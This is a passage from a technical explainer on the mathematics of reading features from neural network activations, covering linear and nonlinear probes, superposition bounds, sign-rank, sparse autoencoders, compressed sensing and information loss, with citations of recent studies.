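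The probe for feature i then outputs zᵢ plus at most k interference terms, each no larger than μ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the total error within ε and gives d = 4k² ln(m)/ε². For 10,000 features, five of them active, and an error of at most 0.5, d is about 3,700. Doubling the number of features adds fewer than 300 dimensions, because m appears only inside the logarithm. Doubling k instead quadruples d to about 14,700, which is more than the 10,000 dimensions needed to give every feature its own.

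Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions can do much better. Their lower bound is of order (k²/log k) log(m/k), provided that m is large compared with k³. It holds even when the probes point in different directions from the features they read. The proof again concerns the matrix M = BᵀA, whose rank is at most d:

1. When feature i is the only active one, its probe must output nearly 1, so every diagonal entry of M is within ε of 1.
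2. A theorem by Alon says that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If d is below the bound, M therefore has an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k in size. The same is true of any smaller matrix made by keeping only the rows and columns of m/(4k + 1) features, so every group of that size contains two features that interfere this strongly.
3. Draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere. Turán's theorem gives the smallest number of lines that a graph can have if every group of a given size contains at least one. Here there must be so many that some row of M has at least 2k large entries.
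4. At least k of those entries have the same sign. If the k corresponding features are active and feature i is not, the interference adds up to more than ε, so probe i is wrong.

The proof only shows that some constant multiplies the bound, so it does not give a minimum number of dimensions for a particular model.

Yes-or-no features have nearly the same lower bound. Garg and colleagues proved that even if each probe's output only has to fall on the right side of that probe's threshold, by any margin, the required number of dimensions is still of order (k²/log k) log(m/k). Adding a constant to the output or passing it through an increasing function does not lower this bound, because neither step changes which of two activations scores higher. A single ReLU neuron, which replaces negative outputs with zero, is therefore no better at telling features apart than the weighted sum inside it.

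Interference depends on the overlap between one feature's probe and another feature's direction, so the directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular. In an extreme example from Garg and colleagues, feature i has direction aᵢ = cᵢ + λa\* and probe bᵢ = cᵢ + λb\*, where c₁, …, c_m, a\* and b\* are nearly perpendicular unit vectors. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while each feature's direction and its own probe have a similarity of only about 0.1. The probes still work because bᵢ·aⱼ is close to 1 when i = j and close to 0 otherwise. High similarity between two features' directions therefore doesn't prove that linear probes will confuse them. However, if all directions and probes have lengths close to 1, different features need nearly perpendicular directions.

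### Ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions

These bounds cover every k-sparse input, including the worst cases. Typical inputs need far fewer dimensions. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, each active on one input in 2,000, so that five are active on average. Each feature's direction is a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions, and the probe for that feature has the same direction.

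The dot product of two random unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions has mean 0 and variance 1/1,000. With five other features active, the interference has a variance of about 5/1,000 and a standard deviation of about 0.07. An active feature raises its probe's output by 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations from the mean output whether the feature is active or not. The number of active features varies, and inputs with ten or more cause most of the errors, but under a normal approximation the overall error rate is still only about one in 20 million readings. Because active features are rare, always answering "no" would also be right 99.95% of the time. A stricter test is the share of "yes" answers that are false, which for this probe would be only about one in 10,000.

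The average R² of the best linear probes is nevertheless only 0.1, because the activation's 1,000 dimensions are shared among 10,000 uncorrelated features. The two results are compatible because R² measures error relative to the feature's variance, which is tiny for a rare feature. A feature that is active on one input in 2,000 has a variance of about 0.0005, while the interference has a variance of 0.005, ten times as much. The probe's output, used directly as an estimate of the feature, has an R² of about −9, far worse than always guessing the mean. Least squares improves on this by shrinking the output to about a tenth of its size. This reduces the small errors on the 1,999 inputs without the feature but makes the estimate much too low on the one input with it.

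Thresholding removes the small errors. If we score the thresholded answers, 0 or 1, as estimates of the features, each has an R² of about 0.9999, and the R² values for all the features add up to almost 10,000. This doesn't violate the limit of 1,000, because that limit applies to weighted sums and thresholding is nonlinear.

Detection can be much poorer at the same average R². If each of the 10,000 features were active half the time, the best linear probes would still have an average R² of 0.1, but thresholding their outputs would correctly identify whether a feature is active only about 63% of the time. We can therefore infer little from an R² of 0.1 about whether a probe can detect a feature unless we also know how often the feature is active.

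Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose that the directions are random and there is no noise besides interference. For any fixed set of k active features, all m outputs are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

The requirement grows with k instead of k² because interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with √k. With 10,000 features, five of them active, and 1,000 dimensions, the probability that any of the 10,000 outputs is off by 0.5 or more is less than three in ten million. Vompa also ran simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions. Where errors were rare, they occurred about as often as a normal approximation predicts.

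The 1,000-dimensional example still fails on some inputs with five active features. By chance, a few of the 9,999 other features overlap with any given feature much more than usual. The five largest overlaps typically add up to about 0.56, so if exactly those five features are active, the probe for the given feature gives a false positive. This combination almost never occurs when features are independent, but in language they are not. Vompa points out that related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions. Their interference then helps when both are present, but an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July" may be harder to read. The k log m result therefore describes a real model only if unrelated features that interfere strongly seldom appear together.

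A network has a harder task than a researcher with probes. A researcher can fit 10,000 probes to one layer, but as Garg and colleagues note, a next layer with 1,000 neurons can apply only 1,000 weighted sums. The network must also compute new features from the old ones and keep interference from building up. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues that alternates layers computing the logical AND of features with layers that correct errors. With d neurons per layer, it can run circuits about d^1.5 wide on sparse yes-or-no inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. Adler and Shavit reached a width close to d² by applying thresholds after each stage.

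### Sign-rank

The k² bound assumes a linear encoder. To see what thresholded probes can do with any encoder, we make a table with a row for each input and a column for each feature, entering +1 where the feature is active and −1 where it isn't. The sign-rank of the table is the smallest rank of any matrix whose entries have the same signs as the table's. In a matrix of rank d, each entry is the dot product of a d-dimensional vector for its row and another for its column. We can treat these vectors as an activation and a probe, so the sign-rank is the smallest d for which some activations and probes reproduce the table with every threshold at zero. Letting each probe have its own threshold lowers the required dimension by at most one.

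Sign-rank can be far below rank because it fixes only the sign of each entry, not its value. For example, if each of m inputs has exactly one active feature, different for each input, the table of ones and zeros is the identity matrix, which has rank m. But thresholded probes need only two dimensions, however large m is, because if the m activations are placed around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the rest.

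Alon, Frankl and Rödl generalised this in 1985, using polynomials. Each feature gets a different number t, and its probe is (1, t, t², …, t^2k). If the activation lists the coefficients of a polynomial of degree 2k, the probe's output is the value of that polynomial at t. Each input then needs a polynomial that is positive at the numbers of the active features and negative at all the others. In order of t, k active features cause at most 2k changes of sign, and a polynomial of degree 2k can have a root at each change. Any table with at most k active features per row therefore has a sign-rank of at most 2k + 1, however many columns it has. Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff later showed that the sign-rank is exactly 2k + 1 if every set of k features occurs and there are at least 3k + 1 features.

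For k = 5, 11 dimensions are therefore enough for 10,000 features or for a billion. Garg and colleagues' bound for thresholds also lets the outputs be arbitrarily close to the thresholds, but it does not contradict this result because it assumes that the activation for a set of features is the sum of those features' vectors. The coefficients of a polynomial instead depend nonlinearly on its roots. The k² requirement therefore comes from combining a linear readout with a linear encoder, and a nonlinear encoder can avoid it.

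Features that tend to occur together can need fewer dimensions still, because the degree of the polynomial depends only on how many times its sign has to change. Badreddine and colleagues applied the polynomial argument to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. In a graph with 14,541 entities, the query with the most correct answers had 4,364, so 8,729 dimensions were enough. After they reordered the entities so that answers to the same query tended to be adjacent, each query's answers formed at most 592 blocks, and 1,185 dimensions were enough.

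### Margins

An 11-dimensional activation for a billion features would be useless in practice, because most outputs would be extremely close to their thresholds. The margin measures this distance. If all activations and probes have length 1, a margin of γ means every output is at least γ when the feature is active and at most −γ when it is not.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, analysed the polynomial construction and found that it guarantees a margin of at least (2m)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4). For 10,000 features with five active, that is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to preserve. With no limit on the dimension, the best margin for all sets of k features is about 1/(2√k), or 0.22 for k = 5. Bangachev and colleagues proved that order k log(m/k) dimensions are necessary and sufficient for a margin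 of this order. A good margin therefore requires more than 2k + 1 dimensions, but the number required grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

The proof that so few dimensions are enough starts with the best activations and probes in a high-dimensional space and compresses the probes with a random projection. There are far too many activations to preserve the dot product of each one with every probe, so the proof instead preserves the largest margin that any activation can achieve for each input. For each input, it negates the probes of the inactive features, leaves the others unchanged, and takes all weighted averages of these vectors. The largest margin equals the length of the shortest average. Every such average is close to an average of a few of the vectors, so the projection only has to preserve the lengths of those simpler averages.

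A larger margin makes the readings more robust to noise and coarse rounding. It also lets the same probes read larger groups of features. If a set of probes can read every group of k features with margin γ, then activations exist that let it read every group of up to k + 2γk features. With k = 25 and the best margin of about 0.1, this extends to groups of 30.

This result addresses a warning about search systems. Many of them turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose dot products with the query are largest, so the query acts as an activation and each document as a probe. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, pointed out that for any fixed dimension, some tables of which documents are relevant to which queries have a sign-rank too high for such a system to reproduce. To find when this happens, they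 made every pair of documents the correct result for some query and optimised the vectors directly, without a language model. For each dimension, they added documents until the optimisation failed. The limit grew roughly with the cube of the dimension, and extrapolating the curve gave about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions.

These limits come from the training method, since a table with two relevant documents per query has sign-rank at most five, however many documents there are. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss function that instead scores each query-document pair separately, and training succeeded in close to five dimensions, almost regardless of the number of documents.

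Real search models do much worse than either experiment would suggest. Weller and colleagues built a test with 50,000 short descriptions of people and simple questions about who likes a given thing. Each question had two correct answers, and the models struggled to place even 20% of the correct answers in their top 100. In a version with only 46 descriptions, directly optimised vectors solved the task with 12 dimensions, but models with far more dimensions still made mistakes. Larger vectors helped, but these mistakes must come from how the models compute their vectors. Similarly, a probe's failure to read many features from an activation is not enough to show that the activation has too few dimensions.

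### Are real features sparse and linear?

How many features a layer can hold in readable form depends on how many are active at once. Suppose a layer with 4,096 dimensions stores a million features in random directions. The construction with nearly perpendicular directions guarantees correct thresholds for every combination of up to four active features. Vompa's formula allows up to 26 if an error on 1% of inputs is acceptable. With 100 active features, the standard deviation of the interference is about 0.16, and a threshold at 0.5 would report roughly 700 absent features on a typical input, seven times the number present. Simple linear probes would therefore work with 20 active features and fail with 100, but nobody can count active features without first deciding what the features are.

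Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, propose a way to settle that. They assume that a model's activations are exactly Az(x), where z(x) lists non-negative feature values for the input x, at most K of them nonzero. They also assume that A does not shrink any vector with at most 2K nonzero entries too much, so two different lists with at most K nonzero values cannot produce the same activation. They prove that the features are essentially unique if every set of K features also occurs with sufficiently varied values. No other description of the same kind uses fewer than K features per input, and one with a shorter list of possible features must use at least 2K for some inputs. They call these essentially unique features atomic.

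Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumptions. Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large learned set. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points find different features. When researchers train a larger SAE, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones. We would expect neither result if there were a single true list of features and every SAE found all of it.

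Their explanation is that most SAEs are too small to find the whole list. They prove that under their assumptions, and with a suitable choice of sparsity, an SAE of limited size approximately recovers the atomic features that are most common in its training data, and a larger one adds rarer ones. This leads to predictions that they tested with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features, trained on two models that turn texts into vectors:

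- **Features should persist as SAEs grow.** About 70% of the features recovered by SAEs of about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes.
- **SAEs trained on different data should share features.** Between 26% and 59% of features matched across pairs of datasets. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- **Broad features that split should return in larger SAEs.** In hierarchies of geography, species and word beginnings, the largest or second-largest SAE recovered the most features at every level. In some cases, broad features became harder to find as the SAE grew and then reappeared.

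These results are good evidence that many directions are stable properties of the models and not accidents of training an SAE, but they are weaker evidence for the full theory. About 30% of the features did not persist, and at least 41% did not match across datasets, which could mean that the SAEs were imperfect or that some of what they found was not atomic. An SAE also represents every activation as a sparse sum of directions, whether or not the model stores information that way, and researchers choose how sparse the sum is. Stable features are therefore compatible with a model that stores only some information sparsely and linearly. Variables such as latitude, which every place has, do not fit naturally into a list of features that are usually zero.

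Even if the theory is right, linear probes may not be able to read every atomic feature. The assumption about A guarantees only that some readout can recover the features. This is possible with order k log(m/k) dimensions, which is fewer than linear probes need to be reliable on every sparse input. SAEs may also be poor at finding features packed this densely. Vompa notes that a standard SAE has much the same limits as a linear probe because it detects each feature with a weighted sum followed by a simple activation function, whereas a transformer has enough layers for the more complicated steps that separate such features.

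## What nonlinear probes can and cannot recover

The earlier encoder x₁ + 2x₂ stored two bits in one number, and the same method works for three. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be independent bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the activation be

y = b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃.

The encoder is the one-row matrix (1, 2, 4). Its rank is 1, so its kernel has two dimensions, but the eight possible inputs give eight different activations, 0 to 7. The difference between two inputs has entries of −1, 0 or 1. If a difference (v₁, v₂, v₃) is in the kernel, then v₁ + 2v₂ + 4v₃ = 0, so v₁ is even and must be 0. By the same argument, v₂ and then v₃ must also be 0.

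A threshold at 3.5 reads b₃ perfectly, but no threshold is right more than 75% of the time for b₂ or 62.5% for b₁. Linear probes that estimate the bits as numbers have R² values of 16/21 for b₃, 4/21 for b₂ and 1/21 for b₁, which again add up to the limit of 1. A nonlinear readout recovers all three bits. It first compares y with 3.5 to get b₃ and subtracts 4b₃, then compares the remainder with 1.5 to get b₂ and subtracts 2b₂, which leaves b₁. Each step is a weighted sum, with or without a threshold, so a small neural network can carry out the whole procedure.

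Packing more bits into one number requires more precision. Ten bits give 1,024 levels, so an error of 0.1% of the range is enough to confuse neighbouring levels. The method also depends on the inputs being bits. If the coordinates could take any value between 0 and 1, the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) would both give y = 1, and no readout could tell them apart.

### Sparse inputs

Inputs with arbitrary real values can also be recovered despite a large kernel if most of their coordinates are zero. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover such inputs from a small number of weighted sums. Let h = Az be the activation, where z has m coordinates and h has d coordinates, and call a vector k-sparse if at most k of its coordinates are nonzero. Among k-sparse inputs, h determines z uniquely if and only if the kernel of A contains no nonzero 2k-sparse vector.

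By the earlier subtraction argument, if two different k-sparse inputs have the same activation, their difference is a nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries. Conversely, any nonzero kernel vector with at most 2k nonzero entries is a sum u + v of two vectors with at most k nonzero entries each. Since A(u + v) = 0, u and −v are different k-sparse inputs with the same activation.

The spark of a matrix is the smallest number of nonzero entries in any nonzero kernel vector, or equivalently the smallest number of linearly dependent columns. Recovery is therefore unique exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. The earlier three-to-two matrix has spark 3, because its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). Its two outputs therefore determine any input with a single nonzero coordinate.

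The spark depends on where the kernel lies. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property* (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012) gives an example matrix with rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Its kernel is also one-dimensional, but consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0, 0), so the spark is only 2. Because the first two columns are identical, no readout can determine which of the first two coordinates is active.

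The spark is at most the rank plus 1, as *Sparse Recovery over Graph Incidence Matrices* (2018) notes, so recovering every k-sparse input requires at least 2k dimensions. *Applications of Compressed Sensing in Communications Networks* (2013) gives the requirement as more than 2k, but the three-to-two matrix allows recovery of every 1-sparse input with exactly two dimensions. If the columns are random, the spark is almost surely d + 1, the largest possible value. In exact arithmetic, 1,000 dimensions could then determine any input with up to 500 active features out of 10,000.

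### Basis pursuit

Even when only one sparse input fits an activation, finding it can be impractical. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Basis pursuit instead solves an easier problem, choosing the z with the smallest |z₁| + … + |z_m| among all those with Az = h.

For the three-to-two matrix and the activation (1, 1), the candidates are (t, t, 1 − t) for any number t. The absolute values of the entries sum to 2|t| + |1 − t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so basis pursuit returns (0, 0, 1). It returns (1, 0, 0) for the activation (1, 0) and (0, 1, 0) for (0, 1). A linear readout that returned the same vectors for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would return their sum, (1, 1, 0), for (1, 1).

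Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input if and only if A has the nullspace property of order k, which means that in every nonzero kernel vector, the k largest absolute values add up to less than half the vector's ℓ1 norm (the sum of all its absolute values). To show that this is sufficient, let z be a k-sparse input and v a nonzero kernel vector. Adding v to z lowers the ℓ1 norm by at most the sum of |vᵢ| over z's nonzero coordinates, and raises it by the sum of |vᵢ| over the other coordinates. The second sum is larger, so z has the smallest ℓ1 norm of all inputs with the same activation. If the property fails for some v, let z equal v on its k largest entries in absolute value and zero elsewhere. Then z − v has the same activation as z and an ℓ1 norm no larger than z's, so basis pursuit may return z − v instead of z.

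This condition is stricter than the one on the spark. The matrix with rows (3, 0, 1) and (0, 3, 1) has spark 3, so its outputs determine every input with one nonzero coordinate. But its kernel contains (1, 1, −3), where the last entry makes up 3/5 of the total absolute value. The inputs (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 0) both give (3, 3), and basis pursuit returns the second because its total is 2 instead of 3. A search for the sparsest solution would return the first.

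The classical k log(m/k) result uses basis pursuit as its readout. Garg and colleagues compared this result with the roughly k² dimensions that linear probes need.

The logarithm appears because a useful readout must also work when the input is only approximately sparse. Wu and Verdú (2012), in *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, quote a lower bound for readouts whose error is at most C times that of the best k-sparse approximation, with errors measured by the sum of absolute differences. Such a readout needs at least k log(m/(2k))/log(4 + 2C) dimensions. For k = 5 active features out of m = 10,000 and C = 2, the bound is 17 dimensions, compared with 10 for unique recovery of exactly sparse inputs.

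When there is noise, A must also not shrink a sparse difference between inputs almost to zero, because that difference would be hard to detect. The restricted isometry property keeps sparse vectors out of both the kernel and the effective kernel by requiring A to multiply the squared length of every sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. Tillmann and Pfetsch cite a result that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input if this holds for all 2k-sparse vectors with δ below √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

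Tillmann and Pfetsch prove that computing the spark, or the best constants in the nullspace and restricted isometry properties, is NP-hard. So even someone who knew all of a network's feature directions might not be able to check what basis pursuit could recover. A simpler test uses the largest dot product μ between two unit columns. Any s columns are independent if (s − 1)μ < 1, by the diagonal-dominance argument used earlier for thresholded probes. For 10,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, μ is about 0.18, so this test guarantees unique recovery for at most three active features, far below the true limit of 500.

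### More coordinates

Basis pursuit needs the feature directions, but most nonlinear probes learn from labelled examples. Many of these are equivalent to a linear probe on a longer list of numbers. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes how a classifier can use a nonlinear function to map the data into a higher-dimensional space, where a linear boundary may separate classes that no linear boundary could separate in the original space. A quadratic probe uses the d original coordinates, their d squares and the d(d − 1)/2 products of pairs of different coordinates. The total is d(d + 3)/2 numbers, or 296,064 for GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations.

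The same limit on total R² applies to the longer list, so for any set of uncorrelated variables, the R² values of the best quadratic probes add up to at most d(d + 3)/2. This higher limit may not improve predictions of the variables of interest. In the packed-bits example, adding y² raises the limit from 1 to 2, but quadratic probes predict the three bits no better than linear ones do. Let u = y − 3.5. Flipping all three bits changes u to −u and leaves u² the same, so u² is uncorrelated with each bit. The extra unit of R² comes from predicting the XORs of pairs of bits: 16/21 for b₂ and b₃, 4/21 for b₁ and b₃, and 1/21 for b₁ and b₂.

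Adding y³ raises the R² from 0.76 to 0.88 for the bit b₃, from 0.19 to 0.46 for b₂, and from 0.05 to 0.17 for b₁. A polynomial of degree 7 can match any function on the eight values of y, so it recovers every bit exactly.

An MLP's output layer is also a linear probe, applied to the last hidden layer. So if one MLP with w units in that hidden layer predicts many uncorrelated variables, its R² values add up to at most w. This limit doesn't apply if researchers train a separate MLP for each variable, because each MLP has its own hidden units.

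More coordinates usually require more data, because the R² a probe appears to reach on pure noise grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. A quadratic probe on GPT-2's activations would need about 7.4 million examples to bring this spurious R² down to 4%. With only 100,000 examples, it could fit almost any labels perfectly. Kernel methods save computation by not computing the products one by one, but they don't reduce the amount of data needed.

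Limiting the size of a probe's weights can reduce the amount of data it needs. *Mathematics of Data Science* proves a bound for linear classifiers in which the number of coordinates does not appear. Suppose the weight vector has length at most B, the vectors it classifies have length at most L, and we want the classifier's output to clear its threshold by a margin of γ. With N training examples, the error rate on new data is at most the share of training examples that miss the margin, plus 2BL/(γ√N), plus a small term that does not depend on the probe. For d coordinates that are each 1 or −1, reading one coordinate gives BL/γ = √d, while reading the product of two with a quadratic probe gives about d/√2. The number of examples the bound requires therefore grows in proportion to d for the linear probe and d² for the quadratic one.

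If a variable depends on only a few products, a probe that favours sparse weights may need far fewer examples. Finding those weights is a compressed sensing problem, in which each example gives one weighted sum of the unknown weights.

### The same kernel with different inputs

Sometimes even a nonlinear probe with unlimited data can't recover anything about the kernel piece of an input. Suppose the encoder is linear and the input coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and equal variances. The probability density of an input x is then proportional to an exponential of its squared length, which is the sum of the squared lengths of its row-space and kernel pieces. The density therefore factors into a function of the row-space piece times a function of the kernel piece, so the two pieces are independent. Since the activation depends only on the row-space piece, it contains no information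 about the kernel piece.

The best estimate of the kernel piece is then its mean, 0, even for a nonlinear readout. Wu and Verdú note that with n coordinates of variance 1 and d measurements, this leaves a total squared error of n − d, which is the dimension of the kernel when the matrix has full rank. They also show that Gaussian inputs are the hardest among those with independent coordinates of a given variance. A linear readout has the same error for all such inputs, but it is guaranteed to be the best possible readout only when they are Gaussian.

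Correlations between Gaussian coordinates do not change this conclusion. The best linear probe uses the correlations, and its remaining error is independent of the activation. A nonlinear probe can still help with a nonlinear target such as x₁².

The three-to-two matrix shows how much the input distribution matters. In each row of the table, the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the best linear probe has the same R² for every coordinate.

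| Distribution of the three inputs | R² of best linear probe | R² of best possible readout |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal values | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Independent fair bits | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| One random coordinate has a normal value, the others are 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

With fair bits, the eight inputs give seven different activations. Only (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) share an activation, and the best estimate of each coordinate from it is 1/2. The best possible R² values for the three coordinates add up to 9/4, which is more than the limit of 2 for linear readouts.

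### Information lost in the encoder

The data-processing inequality, mentioned earlier, gives a limit for any distribution of inputs. Let I(z; h) be the mutual information between a hidden variable z and the activation h, which is the average number of bits that h reveals about z. For a variable that depends on the activation only through the input x, and for any readout g,

I(z; g(h)) ≤ I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x).

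The first inequality holds because g(h) adds no information about z once h is known. The pair (h, g(h)) therefore carries the same information about z as h does, which is at least as much as g(h) carries alone. The second inequality has the same proof, with the encoder in place of the readout.

For the three fair bits, the activation leaves x₁ ambiguous a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.75 of x₁'s 1 bit of information. The best possible accuracy for x₁ is 87.5%, since both values are equally likely in the ambiguous cases. More training data or a larger probe cannot raise this limit, but a probe that also receives another input, such as the activation from another layer, can exceed it.

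Geiger and Kubin measure the information a function loses by how many bits of its input remain unknown when its output is known (*Information Measures for Deterministic Input-Output Systems*, 2013). They prove that when functions are applied in sequence, their losses add. In the same example, the encoder loses 0.25 of the input's 3 bits. A readout that keeps only the first activation coordinate loses another 1.25 bits, for a total of 1.5.

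An input that varies continuously takes infinitely many bits to specify, and a projection can lose infinitely many of them. Geiger and Kubin therefore round the input to finer and finer precision and calculate the fraction of its bits that remain unknown. The limit of this fraction is the relative information loss. For a continuous n-dimensional input, keeping r of the coordinates gives a loss of (n − r)/n. The same holds for any linear map of rank r, because we can rotate the input space so that the kernel lines up with the coordinates that the map drops. The relative information loss is then

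nullity / n,

or 1/3 for the three-to-two matrix.

Unlike nullity, relative loss also applies to nonlinear maps. A ReLU has a relative loss of 1/2 for a continuous input that is negative half the time. Squaring a number removes its sign but has a relative loss of zero, because the sign is only one bit out of infinitely many. Yet no probe on the squared number can predict the sign better than chance if the input is distributed symmetrically around zero.

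The measure can also make a loss seem too large because, like nullity, it counts dimensions without measuring how much they matter. If two Gaussian coordinates have a correlation of 0.999, dropping one still gives a relative loss of 50%, although a linear probe can predict the dropped coordinate from the other with an R² of 0.998. Rounding a continuous number gives a relative loss of 100%, however fine the rounding. Geiger and Kubin point out that relative loss doesn't depend on correlations between kept and dropped coordinates and has no direct connection to squared error.

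### How many dimensions an input needs

The relative loss compares input and output by their information dimension, which Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1959. If we round a variable X down to a multiple of 1/q and let H be the average number of bits needed to specify the result, the information dimension is the limit of H/log₂ q as q grows. When q is large, halving the rounding step adds about one bit to H if X is continuous and none if X has finitely many values, so the information dimension is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A variable drawn from a continuous distribution with probability γ, and from a discrete one otherwise, has information dimension γ.

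For a Gaussian vector, the information dimension is the rank of its covariance matrix. *On the Information Dimension of Stochastic Processes* (Geiger and Koch, 2017) extends this to stationary Gaussian processes, for which the information dimension per time step is an average rank across frequencies.

Wu and Verdú used information dimension to find how far a linear encoder can compress an input and still allow its recovery. Suppose the input has n independent coordinates with the same distribution, each continuous with probability γ and discrete otherwise. As n grows, some linear encoders with slightly more than γn dimensions allow exact recovery with a probability approaching 1. With fewer than γn, no linear encoder and continuous readout can achieve this. If each of 10,000 features is nonzero 5% of the time, with continuous values when active, the limit is about 500 dimensions. Fully continuous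 inputs have γ = 1 and can't be compressed. For bits, γ = 0, so any fixed positive ratio of dimensions to n is enough as n grows. This limit applies only to recovering the whole input.

The limit is about half of the 2k dimensions needed to recover every k-sparse input, because the theorem allows errors on rare inputs. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) has a kernel spanned by (1, 1, 1, −1). The inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1) have the same activation, so no probe can recover every input with two nonzero coordinates from these three dimensions. But (x₁, x₂, 0, 0) shares its activation with another input with two nonzero coordinates only if x₁ = x₂, which has probability zero when x₁ and x₂ are independent and continuously distributed.

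Alberti, Bölcskei and colleagues (2016), in *Lossless Linear Analog Compression*, prove a version for inputs of fixed size. If exactly s coordinates are nonzero, at random positions and with Gaussian values, then almost every linear encoder with more than s output dimensions allows recovery with zero probability of error. Their proof uses the fact that, for any given set of dimension below d, the kernel of almost every matrix with d rows contains no nonzero point of the set. They also construct a two-dimensional set in three-dimensional space that a single linear measurement maps one-to-one, so a set's dimension is not always a lower bound on the number of measurements needed. A smoothness condition on the distribution rules out such cases.

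A continuous nonlinear encoder also cannot beat Wu and Verdú's limit if the readout is robust, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the activation. Without robustness, an encoder could store many real numbers in one by interleaving their digits, but a tiny error in that one number could completely change some of the recovered numbers.

Even robust readouts become very sensitive to noise as the number of dimensions nears the limit. For 10,000 features that are each active 5% of the time, Wu and Verdú's formula bounds the noise amplification at a factor of about 29 with 2,000 dimensions, 1,100 with 1,000, and 4 × 10¹⁰ with 600. They don't establish how much a better readout could improve on these figures.

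Practical methods such as basis pursuit also need considerably more dimensions than the limit, especially for very sparse inputs. *Achieving the Fundamental Limit of Lossless Analog Compression via Polarization* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents an efficient method that reaches the limit for large inputs. The encoder applies a fixed transform to the input and keeps only the transformed coordinates that are hard to predict from earlier ones. The readout then fills in the others in order. But the method needs both this specially designed encoder and the distribution of the inputs, and a researcher probing a trained network has neither.

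### Compressing before probing

Researchers sometimes compress activations before fitting a nonlinear probe. If the compression is a matrix C, no probe placed after it can distinguish two activations that differ by a vector in the kernel of C.

Suppose an activation has 100 independent coordinates. The first stores a binary variable as 0.1 or −0.1, and the others have a standard deviation of 1. Keeping only the 50 leading principal components discards the first coordinate, because it has the lowest variance. An MLP on those components can then predict the variable no better than chance, even though a linear probe on the full activation would recover it perfectly.

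The first layer of an MLP can itself be such a compression. If it has w units and w is less than d, the probe ignores at least d − w dimensions of the activation. The number of units required depends on the variable. The product of two independent Gaussian coordinates, for example, is not a function of any single weighted sum of them, but two sums are enough, since

h₁h₂ = [(h₁ + h₂)² − (h₁ − h₂)²] / 4.

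Hernandez and Andreas trained the projection together with the rest of the probe, so the projection can keep the directions needed for the task. Principal component analysis may discard those directions because it chooses which ones to keep without using the labels.

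## How much nonlinear probes gain on real models

In constructed examples with packed bits or XORs, a nonlinear probe recovers variables that a linear probe recovers poorly or not at all. The erasure experiments don't show how often trained networks store variables in such forms, because an eraser removes exactly the information that linear probes use. A fairer test fits both kinds of probe to the same unedited activations and scores them on new examples. Several teams ran this test in 2026, and for most variables an MLP probe did little or no better than a linear one.

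### Small gains and losses

Kavuri, Elenjical and Varma (2026), in *Anticipating Errors Before Generation*, tested whether a language model's activations reveal the misconception behind a wrong answer to a maths question. They probed six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using 565 wrong answers that illustrate 23 misconceptions, such as rounding down instead of up. The test questions always came from topics absent from the training data. The score was macro-F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses in each category and averages the results. Random guessing scores about 0.04, and linear probes scored between 0.33 and 0.39 when the prompt included the wrong answer. The researchers also probed each model after the question alone, giving 12 comparisons. An MLP with 128 hidden units scored lower than the linear probe in 11 of them, and the differences ranged from −0.024 to +0.012.

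An MLP can reproduce any linear probe, because w·h = ReLU(w·h) − ReLU(−w·h). With unlimited data and perfect training, it would never score lower than one, so the lower scores probably reflect overfitting. The MLP's first layer has 4,096 × 128 = 524,288 weights for Llama 3.1 8B, and each training run used only about 450 examples. Kavuri and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger dataset, in which the probes predicted which of 25 concepts, such as simple interest, a word problem requires. With 15,384 examples from 3,846 questions, the MLP scored higher in all 12 comparisons, but only by 0.007 to 0.032. The linear probes scored 0.73 to 0.80.

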